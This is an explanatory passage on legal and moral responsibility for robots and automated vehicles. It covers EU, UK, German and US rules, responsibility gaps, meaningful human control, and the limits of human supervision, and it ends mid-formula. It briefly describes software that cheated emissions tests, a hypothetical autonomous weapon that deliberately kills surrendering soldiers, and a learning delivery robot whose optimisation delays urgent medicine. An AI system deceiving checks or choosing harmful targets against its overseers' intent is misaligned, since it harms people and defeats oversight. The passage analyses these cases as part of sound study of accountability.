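The factory had duties as an employer all along. EU workplace law requires special inspections of equipment after modifications that could make it unsafe, and employers remain responsible for safety even though workers have duties too. So the factory could not defend itself just by saying that the worker should not have crouched there.

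As manufacturer, it should also have assessed the new cell before using it. The Regulation requires an independent assessment of machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is arguable whether this covers a model that engineers retrain once and then leave alone. The answer also affects how the AI Act applies, because the camera system is high-risk under the product route only if the law requires an independent assessment.

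Who owes the worker compensation depends partly on what caused the injury. If the retrained camera system was defective, the factory is the obvious party to hold liable. If the arm's original brake failed and the refit had not affected it, the factory has a defence, and the worker can claim against the arm maker under the older product liability rules, because the arm reached the market in 2025. If the brake and the camera system both failed, both companies may be liable. A court may first have to decide whether a factory that modifies a machine purely for its own use has "put it into service". National law can also limit claims against employers. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance normally pays an injured worker and shields the employer from lawsuits unless the injury was intentional.

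The factory may also struggle to fulfil its new role. Its engineers need to know how the original camera system was trained and where it tended to fail before they can properly assess a retrained version. Article 25 of the AI Act would require the first provider to share this information, but that rule does not cover high-risk AI in machinery and is not among those the Commission must copy. Unless its contract gives it access, the factory could have a manufacturer's duties but lack the information needed to carry them out.

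The result would be different if the integrator had planned the refit by designing the cell to work with the fence open, testing the longer gripper and specifying how customers could retrain the cameras. The factory would then probably remain a user if it followed the instructions, and the integrator would have to explain why those instructions did not mention crouching people.

### Automated vehicles in Britain and Germany

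Road law traditionally puts most duties on the driver. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides them among new roles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene.

An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes general responsibility for how a vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the entity, order changes or suspend the authorisation. The entity and certain managers can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false safety information.

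Some vehicles will still need a person who can take over. While the vehicle drives itself, that person is the user-in-charge and is immune from prosecution for how it drives. For example, a user-in-charge would not commit an offence if the car ran a red light, but must still have insurance and be fit to drive. When the vehicle issues a "transition demand", the person has a set period to take control, and the immunity ends when that period ends. The vehicle must be able to cope safely if the person fails to respond. This rule addresses the weakness of Level 3 automation, which relies on the person to take over.

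Other vehicles will travel with no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during these journeys, such as a vehicle breaking down or blocking a road. The operator and the self-driving entity may be the same company. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the vehicle's insurer pay victims first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

German law requires driverless vehicles in approved operating areas to have a human technical supervisor. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly, but can switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue alone. If the vehicle stops itself for safety, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures. The vehicle must check manoeuvres that the supervisor orders, refuse any that would endanger people, and make itself safe instead.

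German law requires the vehicle's keeper to maintain it and ensure that someone supervises it. The keeper is also strictly liable for injuries, up to a legal maximum, and must have insurance that covers the supervisor. The remote supervisor therefore has explicit duties, but victims do not have to rely on that person's money for compensation.

### The American rules of 2026

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and decide most questions of liability. NHTSA long wrote these standards assuming a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that people will never drive. These vehicles would still have to meet the performance requirements for braking.

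The proposal was still pending on 30 July, when NHTSA approved paid rides in Zoox's robotaxis, which have no steering wheel, subject to state and local permission. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not given detailed evidence of safety. Removing the controls means that passengers cannot have a duty to take over driving, and it makes the company's evidence more important.

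NHTSA is also planning standards for how automated vehicles behave. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The plan followed cases in which Waymo's robotaxis drove at speed through construction zones and failed to stop for school buses.

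Police, firefighters and ambulance crews have had particular trouble with driverless vehicles that block emergency scenes. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". In a statement quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the Department of Transportation said a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

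So far, however, this is mostly a demand. In July, NHTSA called on developers to fix the problem and planned meetings with them. It can investigate vehicles and seek recalls, but it has not yet made a specific federal rule about first responders. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, asked the agency in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) to revise its interim guidance because crews could not move vehicles quickly enough, and to include expectations for remote assistance. Until the rules are clearer, a firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking a hydrant in effect has the new task of dealing with it, much like the hospital employee whom remote support asks to move a bed.

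Regulators also lack some of the evidence they need to judge the companies. ABC News reports criticism from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that most companies do not disclose how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

### Do legal roles match practical control?

The argument for making manufacturers strictly liable is largely about information. The maker of a robot knows how it works, can compare failures across many customers and may be able to correct them all with one update. An injured pedestrian can do none of this. The maker can also insure itself and spread the cost over every robot it sells. Strict liability gives a company less reason to blame whichever person was close enough to stop the robot.

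This argument is strongest for a robotaxi company that designs, updates and operates its own fleet. The maker of a factory arm has much less control after the sale, because it does not choose the gripper, the fence or the pace of work. If the maker had to pay for every injury, the employer would have less reason to keep the fence in place. The maker would also have a good reason to prevent customers from modifying its product, as the designers of Akrich's solar lighting kit did when they sealed the battery. Customers might then be unable to make changes that improve safety.

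Shared duties follow practical control more closely, but each party can blame another for the failure, and the victim may lack the documents to prove otherwise. The new Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. It is probably best to let the victim claim from a party that is easy to identify and have the companies divide the cost afterwards. Britain's insurance rule for automated vehicles already works this way.

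Paying victims fairly does not ensure that the right person prevents the accident. Small adjustments often shift control over a robot without crossing the fixed thresholds at which legal roles change. The hospital manager who extended badge access to the delivery robot's drawers used a setting that the maker had supplied. That change contributed to the misdelivery, but it would almost certainly not have made the hospital legally the robot's manufacturer. The technician who rerouted the robot is in a similar position. In Germany, a technical supervisor for a driverless vehicle has statutory duties, but a technician who supports a hospital robot has mainly those set by the employer's procedures and the support contract, along with the general duty to take care.

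## Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

In the misdelivery case, a technician chose the detour past ward 5, so an investigator had at least one person to question. Suppose instead that a software update lets the delivery robot learn its own order of stops. Over a few weeks, it learns to leave ward 4 until last because this makes its rounds faster on average. One morning an urgent antibiotic reaches ward 4 forty minutes late, and the patient becomes seriously ill. Nobody chose the delay. The maker tested the software, the manager saw average delivery times fall, and the pharmacist loaded the bag promptly.

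The law may still make somebody pay for a harm, but it is less clear that anybody deserves blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, although it seems that somebody should answer for it. This excludes accidents that people accept as bad luck. The best-developed proposal for preventing such gaps is meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that an investigator be able to trace its conduct to a person who can answer for it.

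### Why learning machines might leave nobody to blame

The best-known argument for responsibility gaps dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual tells users what a machine will do, and so passes control of it from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle answers for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer answers, because no user could expect that from a candle. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

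1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this knowledge and control over some of what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot bear blame.
4. Some of the harms it causes will therefore have nobody to answer for them.

Matthias concentrates on how makers lose control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect, explain and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as many connection strengths, which nobody can read like a list of rules, so engineers can only test it and watch the results. With reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, the learning may continue while the machine is in use. The maker then has to permit some errors, because the machine could not adapt without them. The machine's surroundings determine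 part of what the programmer no longer controls.

One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. The late antibiotic is the same kind of case. Good average performance does little for the one patient who had to wait, and Matthias doesn't accept a statistic as an answer to who is responsible.

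Matthias argues that a human supervisor would not always help. Sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building involve too many variables for anyone to control in real time, and a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist would be pointless if it needed one to check it.

Makers can avoid part of the problem by freezing the software before delivery, so that the robot stops learning. They still can't read the network line by line, but they can test the version that the hospital will use. The argument is therefore strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery.

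### Sparrow's weapon that chooses its targets

Matthias mostly assumes that machines cannot bear blame. Sparrow (2007) argues for this claim in *Killer Robots*, using an imagined aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither its sensors nor its orders are at fault. The aircraft has reasons, perhaps to frighten other soldiers or to avenge destroyed robots, and a human who did the same would be charged with war crimes.

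Sparrow asks whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer if the machine really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would owe it compensation if they punished it by mistake. An army with machines like that would have gained little, because it would have to care about their deaths as it does about those of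 human soldiers.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, so it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons at all. Matthias had concluded that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough independence to escape a commander's control but not enough understanding to deserve punishment. The comparison works for the imagined aircraft, which has its own purposes, but less well for existing robots. A post on the Frankfurt School blog distinguishes weak autonomy from strong autonomy, which includes choosing one's own objectives, and argues that the strong kind can shift moral responsibility away from others. The delivery robot chose an order of stops, but people chose the objective of finishing the rounds quickly. Matthias's argument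 is harder to dismiss this way because it relies on unpredictability, not on the machine having purposes.

### Somebody switched the learning on

Nobody controlled the order of stops that morning, but the decision to let a learning robot carry medicines was under human control. The risk was also broadly foreseeable, since a robot that minimises average time will probably make some ward wait. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes this point about a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. The manager can be culpable for a crash without having foreseen that particular crash.

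Matthias anticipates part of this. He accepts that a maker may be at fault for selling an adaptive lift without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer machine to sell. The lack of a safer alternative is plausible for exploring Mars, but it is a poor excuse in the hospital, where a robot with a fixed order of stops was already doing the job. If a simpler machine would have been good enough, whoever chose the learning one should at least be able to explain that choice.

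This still leaves some cases open. Suppose the manager ran a trial, consulted the wards and kept urgent drugs off the robot, and the antibiotic became urgent only after it had left the pharmacy. The manager can explain the decision to use the robot but has done nothing wrong. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, find such gaps acceptable, since bridges also collapse occasionally without anyone being culpable. Their conditions are that engineers have made failures as rare as is technologically feasible and that the risk to each person is as small as possible.

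Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for machines that several parties keep changing. If engineers decide how much safety is feasible, they may sincerely conclude that nobody in their profession is ever to blame. For a similar reason, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is closer to Simpson and Müller, arguing that autonomous systems need not create gaps and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. The comparison with bridges seems right as long as there is a standard of care that people outside the firm have had a chance to question. Such a standard may not exist yet for a robot that learns its own route through a hospital.

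### Can a company answer when no employee can?

Matthias and Sparrow mostly look for an individual to hold responsible. But people generally regard companies as moral agents that can be responsible for what they do, according to *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023). Holding the company responsible could close some gaps. One team at the robot's maker may have known that the software minimised average time, while another knew that hospitals put urgent drugs in the drawers. Neither team could have foreseen the late antibiotic, but the company had both pieces of information and could have arranged for the teams to talk. The company can also do things that no employee could do alone, such as apologise as a firm, correct every robot and compensate the patient.

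Responsibility can also disappear inside companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability through the problem of many hands long before machines could learn. A rich company may treat fines as a running cost, and blaming the company may give every person in it an excuse. The case of the late antibiotic also involves at least two organisations. The maker can blame the hospital for choosing what to carry, and the hospital can blame the maker for choosing what to optimise.

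Blaming the company is therefore probably fair in the antibiotic case, but the company then has to decide who will do something differently. Otherwise it has accepted the blame, but no one has taken on the duty to prevent the next delay.

### Could the robot bear a share?

If a company can be responsible without being human, perhaps a machine could be too. In *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, Strasser (2021) asks when people might reasonably assign an artificial agent part of the moral responsibility for something they did with it. She treats moral agency as a matter of degree. On her view, a machine might qualify in a minimal way if it can influence the outcome of an interaction and anticipate what its partner will do. It wouldn't have to be conscious, which she thinks machines are unlikely to be.

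Strasser then compares two kinds of reason for giving someone a larger share of responsibility. One is ability, such as being able to foresee the consequences or intervene. The other is an established relationship, such as that between parent and child. When an adult and a child act together, both kinds of reason usually support giving the adult the larger share. They can conflict when a person acts with a machine, because the machine may process more information than the person and act before the person can react, while the established practice is to hold its makers and users responsible. Strasser takes this conflict as a reason to ask whether the practice should change for certain machines.

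The hospital robot had better information about travel times than the pharmacist did, which would count towards giving it a share of responsibility under the ability criteria. But it would first have to qualify as a social partner. That is unlikely for a cart that cannot tell people from objects, though more sophisticated robots may be better candidates.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that responsibility stays with people. In their account, users, designers and artefacts produce a result together, but only the people act with intentions, and the artefact is just one of the causes. They illustrate this with the Volkswagen software that cheated in emissions tests. The fraud would have been impossible without the software, yet the software did not intend to deceive anybody. This example is slightly easy because people at the company did intend the deception. Nobody intended the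 antibiotic to be late, so showing that the robot had no intentions does not by itself identify a person to blame.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older question about how much responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Existing robots cannot be responsible if that means being a fitting target of resentment, but the question is more open if responsibility depends more on influence and foresight.

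In practice, a robot that bore a third of the responsibility could not sincerely explain itself to the patient, make amends or mind the criticism. Unless a person took over that third, the patient would be owed less. Sharing responsibility with existing robots would therefore tend to create the gap it was meant to fill. Sommerville's rule that a machine can hold causal but not consequential responsibility remains safer for a hospital.

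### Four kinds of gap

Much of this argument is about blame, but people can reasonably want other things after the late delivery. The patient's family, for instance, may care more about an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which can occur separately. The examples in the table come from the invented hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | The late antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
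| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | The maker, the manager and the pharmacist all took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others what they did and why | The pharmacist cannot tell the family why the robot went to ward 4 last |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A public hospital cannot answer an inspector because the software is a trade secret |
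| Active responsibility | People who know about their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers looked only at average times, and nobody thought it was their job to ask about urgent drugs |

Learning software is only one cause of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American states that automated decisions about welfare benefits. She found that private contractors were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes. Commercial secrecy and outsourcing can prevent an explanation even when the program is simple.

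The distinction also shows why popular remedies tend to be partial. Software that explains its decisions could help the pharmacist talk to the family, but if the explanation is available only to experts some time afterwards, it would not have helped anyone prevent the delay. Strict liability can compensate the patient after an injury, but it does little about risky conduct that has not yet hurt anybody. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that either remedy can distract from the others.

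Active responsibility deserves the most attention from designers, because it is the only one of the four that people can exercise before harm occurs. If an engineer had asked what the drawers would contain, the robot might have had a rule for urgent medicines. The original misdelivery involved no learning, but it also had an active responsibility gap, because nobody had the duty to warn wards about changes to the order of stops.

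### Taking responsibility without being to blame

People sometimes accept responsibility that nobody could have forced on them. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens use this to answer Sparrow. They propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even with no other causal link to its actions.

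*Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025), by Conradie and Nagel, applies the same idea to autonomous technologies in general. It proposes that people should take responsibility for some outcomes even where others cannot rightly hold them responsible. This idea has a long history in moral philosophy. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but most people would think something was wrong with a driver who shrugged and said it had nothing to do with them.

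In the hospital example, the manager could visit the patient's family, explain the decision to use a learning robot, apologise and make sure the software is changed. This would largely close the gap in moral accountability. It would not close the culpability gap, because the manager lacked the necessary control at the time. Coming forward would be a decent thing to do, but it would not be an admission of guilt, so it would not justify punishing the manager.

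The proposal is also open to abuse. A hospital could write responsibility for whatever the robot does into a junior technician's contract and call the signature voluntary. Champagne and Tonkens's requirement that the person have high standing gives some protection, and requiring that the person also be able to change or withdraw the robot would help. A director who accepts responsibility on those terms has a reason to ask difficult questions before signing.

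### Tracking and tracing

It would be better to design the system so that fewer gaps arise. "Meaningful human control" was originally a phrase from the political debate on autonomous weapons, where many people agreed on the words before anyone had defined them. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions, called tracking and tracing. In the more detailed wording that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use, they are:

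- Tracking: the whole socio-technical system demonstrably responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: for each relevant action of the system, there is at least one person in the chain of design, development and use who knows enough about what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it, and be capable of fulfilling that role.

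The conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their view, people are responsible for actions that come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Someone acting out of habit can meet this standard without making a conscious decision at the time. Similarly, meaningful human control doesn't require anybody to steer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a driverless car might be under such control on a dedicated lane with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic, while many machines on a present-day battlefield would not.

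The learning delivery robot fails the tracking condition because the pharmacist's good reason for wanting the antibiotic to arrive quickly did not affect the order of stops. An "urgent" button on the loading screen would fix this if it moved the ward to the front of the queue. A technician who drove the robot by joystick without knowing what was in the drawer would have far more control in the everyday sense, but the system would still not respond to the pharmacist's reason.

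It is harder to decide whose reasons count. The pharmacist wants speed for one patient, the manager wants short rounds, and visitors want the robot out of their way. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the idea that needs resolving before designers can apply it. If "reasons" means whatever the people in charge want, a robot that served a reckless manager would meet the standard. The alternative is to count what they ought to want, which someone has to settle before the engineers can start.

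Identifying everyone whose reasons shape a system can also broaden an investigation that is too narrow. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's wish to test unfinished technology on public roads and the state's wish to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the state therefore both bear some moral culpability, at least until they can show otherwise, and owe the public an explanation.

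### Four design properties, tried out on the delivery robot

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can look for. Very roughly, the first two below help with tracking and the other two with tracing.

The system should have an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it may operate. The robot's specification covers slopes, door widths and maximum loads, but not urgency. The maker and the hospital could agree that the robot may reorder stops when it carries linen or routine stock but must go straight to the ward with anything marked urgent.

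People and machines should also have suitable and compatible representations of the situation. When the pharmacist enters "ward 4", they assume the robot will go there next, but the software adds the ward to a list of stops. Nobody notices the mismatch because the pharmacist and the software are both working normally. A screen that showed the expected arrival time before the drawer closed would reveal the mismatch while the pharmacist could still call a porter.

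A person's responsibility for a system should match their ability and authority to control it. The hospital's procedures make the pharmacist answerable for late medicines, but the pharmacist can neither change the order of the robot's stops nor call it back. The hospital can give the pharmacist a recall button or make the manager answerable instead, who can switch off the robot's learning.

Finally, there should be explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The robot's log records that the software changed the order of stops, but not who decided to allow such changes in a hospital or whether that person knew the software considered only average times. The manager could approve the function in writing after the maker explains its limits, and the log could refer to that approval each time the order changes.

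With these repairs, the robot would have taken the antibiotic first, and the pharmacist would have seen when to expect it. But the repairs would not cover a bag that becomes urgent on the way. A nurse on ward 4 would notice the patient getting worse but have no way to tell the robot, so the system would again fail to respond to a good reason. Letting wards mark a delivery as urgent would help, as long as they didn't mark every delivery that way.

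The properties are therefore useful for finding faults but not as a pass mark, because words such as "suitable" and "match" leave a lot to judgement. Two competent engineers could disagree, for example, about whether an arrival time on a screen is enough.

### Staying capable of responsibility in a crisis

A person who understands a system on the first day may not be able to answer for it a year later. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines this problem in teams of people and drone swarms that respond to disasters. The drones in a swarm each follow simple local rules and coordinate among themselves, so an operator supervises the whole swarm and cannot direct every drone. Longo reviews existing research for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that is developing such teams, and offers his recommendations as working hypotheses.

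Longo objects to accounts of responsibility that require a person who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness. He prefers the philosopher Maureen Sie's comparison between moral life and road traffic. A competent driver recognises reasons to slow down, responds to them and learns from other people's complaints, without deliberating over every movement. On this view, we should ask whether the organisation and the interface maintain these abilities in an operator over months and years.

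Remote triage, in which drones help decide which casualties need attention first, shows how the abilities can gradually weaken. In one study that Longo cites, a drone's estimates of heart rate had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed altogether in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. If the interface reduces this to a category and a single confidence score, the operator sees little of the uncertainty behind the decision they are approving. The organisation then builds its procedures around approvals, and its log records that the operator approved the category, which makes the operator look responsible after a mistake.

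Longo raises a related worry about systems that estimate an operator's workload from signals such as brain activity and heart rate, and give tasks to the swarm when the operator seems overloaded. This may prevent errors at the time. But if the system regularly takes over the difficult cases, operators lose the practice they need to develop judgement, while remaining answerable for the decisions. They may also be unable to tell why control has shifted.

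His remedies are mostly modest. Interfaces should show operators where sensors disagree and what role they currently have. Logs should record the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. Reviews should distinguish between overload or lack of competence, culpable rule-breaking, and reasonable disagreement with the rule. A hospital could make the same distinctions when reviewing a late delivery, since a pharmacist who missed an alert during an emergency needs different treatment from one who had switched the alerts off.

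Assessing competence over time can reveal lapses that a single check of the tracing condition would miss. The pharmacist may have passed the robot course in January and forgotten by June how to recall the robot, because there had never been a need to. But lasting competence can't replace the power to intervene. An alert, well-trained operator with no way to stop a drone cannot prevent what it does next. Longo accepts this too, and wants people and institutions to keep control over a mission's purpose, its limits and any morally significant classifications.

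### When the named person is powerless

A hospital could meet all these requirements on paper. Suppose it names the night pharmacist as the robot's supervisor. The pharmacist has taken the course, signed a statement accepting the role and received a recall button, and the log links every change of route to the pharmacist's name. An auditor who read the files would find knowledge, awareness, authority and a clear link to a person. But the pharmacist works alone at night, preparing medicines for the whole building. The button stops all the robots at once, and the manager complains whenever anyone uses it.

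Defenders of meaningful human control can answer that this hospital does not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person able to fulfil the role. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say they want to avoid scapegoating people who had no fair chance to prevent a harm. They also describe the opposite failure, in which managers have the technical ability to prevent accidents but not the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but not the skill. Their combined abilities do not satisfy the condition, because no one person has them all.

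This answer is correct as a matter of definition, but it helps the pharmacist less, because capacity is much harder to document than a signature. Longo makes the same complaint about nominal supervisors and borrows a stricter list from Sterz and colleagues, who say effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The night pharmacist has good intentions and some knowledge, but has the power mainly on paper and has little self-control to spare when three wards are calling. Longo also cites Ben Green's warning that rules requiring a human in the loop can encourage people to approve whatever the machine proposes, and can shift responsibility from institutions to frontline staff. The pharmacist would then be in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little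 power to prevent.

A hospital could run an unannounced drill to test whether a pharmacist can control a delivery robot in practice. On an ordinary night, it could send out a dummy bag marked urgent, let the robot take it the wrong way and see whether the pharmacist notices, understands the problem and recalls the robot in time. It should also look at what happens to the pharmacist afterwards, since people are less likely to use a recall button if doing so gets them into trouble. One drill would provide little evidence of how much supervisors improve results in general, which needs proper measurement, but it could easily show that a particular post is unworkable.

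If competent people keep failing the drill, the hospital has to change the staffing, the button or the robot, because more training is unlikely to help. Until it does, the manager who can make those changes is a better person to name as responsible than the pharmacist, who has no control over them.

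## What a supervising human can contribute

People who mostly watch machines find it hard to notice a rare failure, and harder still to carry out a procedure they have never needed. A night pharmacist who fails an unannounced drill may therefore still be competent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described these difficulties of monitoring machines more than forty years ago. Researchers have since measured how long people need to take over from a machine and how much their decisions affect the outcome.

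### Why the remaining work gets harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and they become harder once the routine work is automated because operators get less practice.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching automatic controls may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which is when they need more skill than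 usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never get the same practice. A hospital could face this problem a few years after buying robots. Pharmacists who once sent porters with every bag know whom to ring when a bag is late, but newer colleagues may not.

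Operators also need to know what is happening at the moment. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to start without that preparation, much like a remote technician who opens an alert from a stopped robot.

### Attention and complacency

People are bad at watching a machine, as well as at taking over from it. Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

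Operators also check a system less carefully after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers call this complacency, but up to a point it is sensible to check a machine less when it is almost never wrong. The machine can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a delivery robot that keeps avoiding a faulty lift will still arrive, so nobody may investigate until the other lift fails as well.

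Bainbridge adds a more basic objection. If a hospital uses a computer because it weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, no person can check each decision as the computer makes it. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The job can also be unpleasant, since it combines boredom with a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Running it manually was against the managers' wishes, but it probably kept the operators in practice.

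*Ironies of Automation* brings together earlier studies and practical experience but does not measure how quickly skill declines in any particular job. The half-hour limit applies to people waiting for rare signals, so it fits the night pharmacist better than a technician who handles an alert every few minutes, to whom it may not apply.

### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have studied handovers most closely in cars, where Level 3 automation relies on the driver to take over on request. "Takeover time" usually means the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first steering or braking.

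*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

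Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, participants braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, perhaps because they had no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on motivation as well as ability, and Zhang and colleagues think this distinction needs more research.

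They found longer average takeover times when:

- the situation was less urgent
- the driver was holding a device such as a phone
- the driver was doing something else that required looking away from the road
- the driver had not yet experienced a takeover in that experiment
- the car gave only a visual request, or none, instead of a sound or vibration.

Age had no consistent effect.

A quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. Under the definition Liang and colleagues use, takeover time typically ends when the driver turns the wheel by more than about two degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than a tenth of its travel. A startled driver can do either and still steer into another car. Martens and Zhang, who helped write the meta-analysis, point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that the analysis covered takeover time but not quality, and that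 individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest.

These slow drivers matter most for safety. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need almost six seconds. If a car allowed only the average time, a large minority of drivers would need longer.

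Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when the car gives the driver more time than they are likely to need, but worse when it gives them far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. They do not establish how long the buffer should be, and the car would have to recognise a slow driver before the emergency.

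Recent experiments look more closely at attention and takeover quality. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) relates drivers' awareness of the traffic and their spare mental capacity to their reaction times, their own ratings and objective measures of quality. The drivers take over in nine simulated scenarios that combine three traffic densities with three distracting tasks. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers do a memory task in a simulator at Delft University of Technology and take over nine times. Each request comes 30 to 60 seconds after the automation starts.

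Varying the delay stops people from predicting the request, but a minute is hardly long enough for anyone to become complacent. By the ninth request the driver has also practised eight times, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster after previous takeovers. Experiments like this one are good for studying drivers who are interrupted, but they probably underestimate how hard taking over is for someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months.

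### Measuring the human share

A supervisor who has no information or ability that the machine lacks can contribute little, even with plenty of time. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose quantifying that contribution as the person's causal responsibility, which is the average share of the result that the machine's information does not account for.

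The calculation uses entropy, which in information theory is a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because the answer to one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. If it lands heads 90% of the time, its entropy is 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right but not always. In general:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

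Here p(z) is the probability of each possible outcome z, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Douer and Meyer define human responsibility as:

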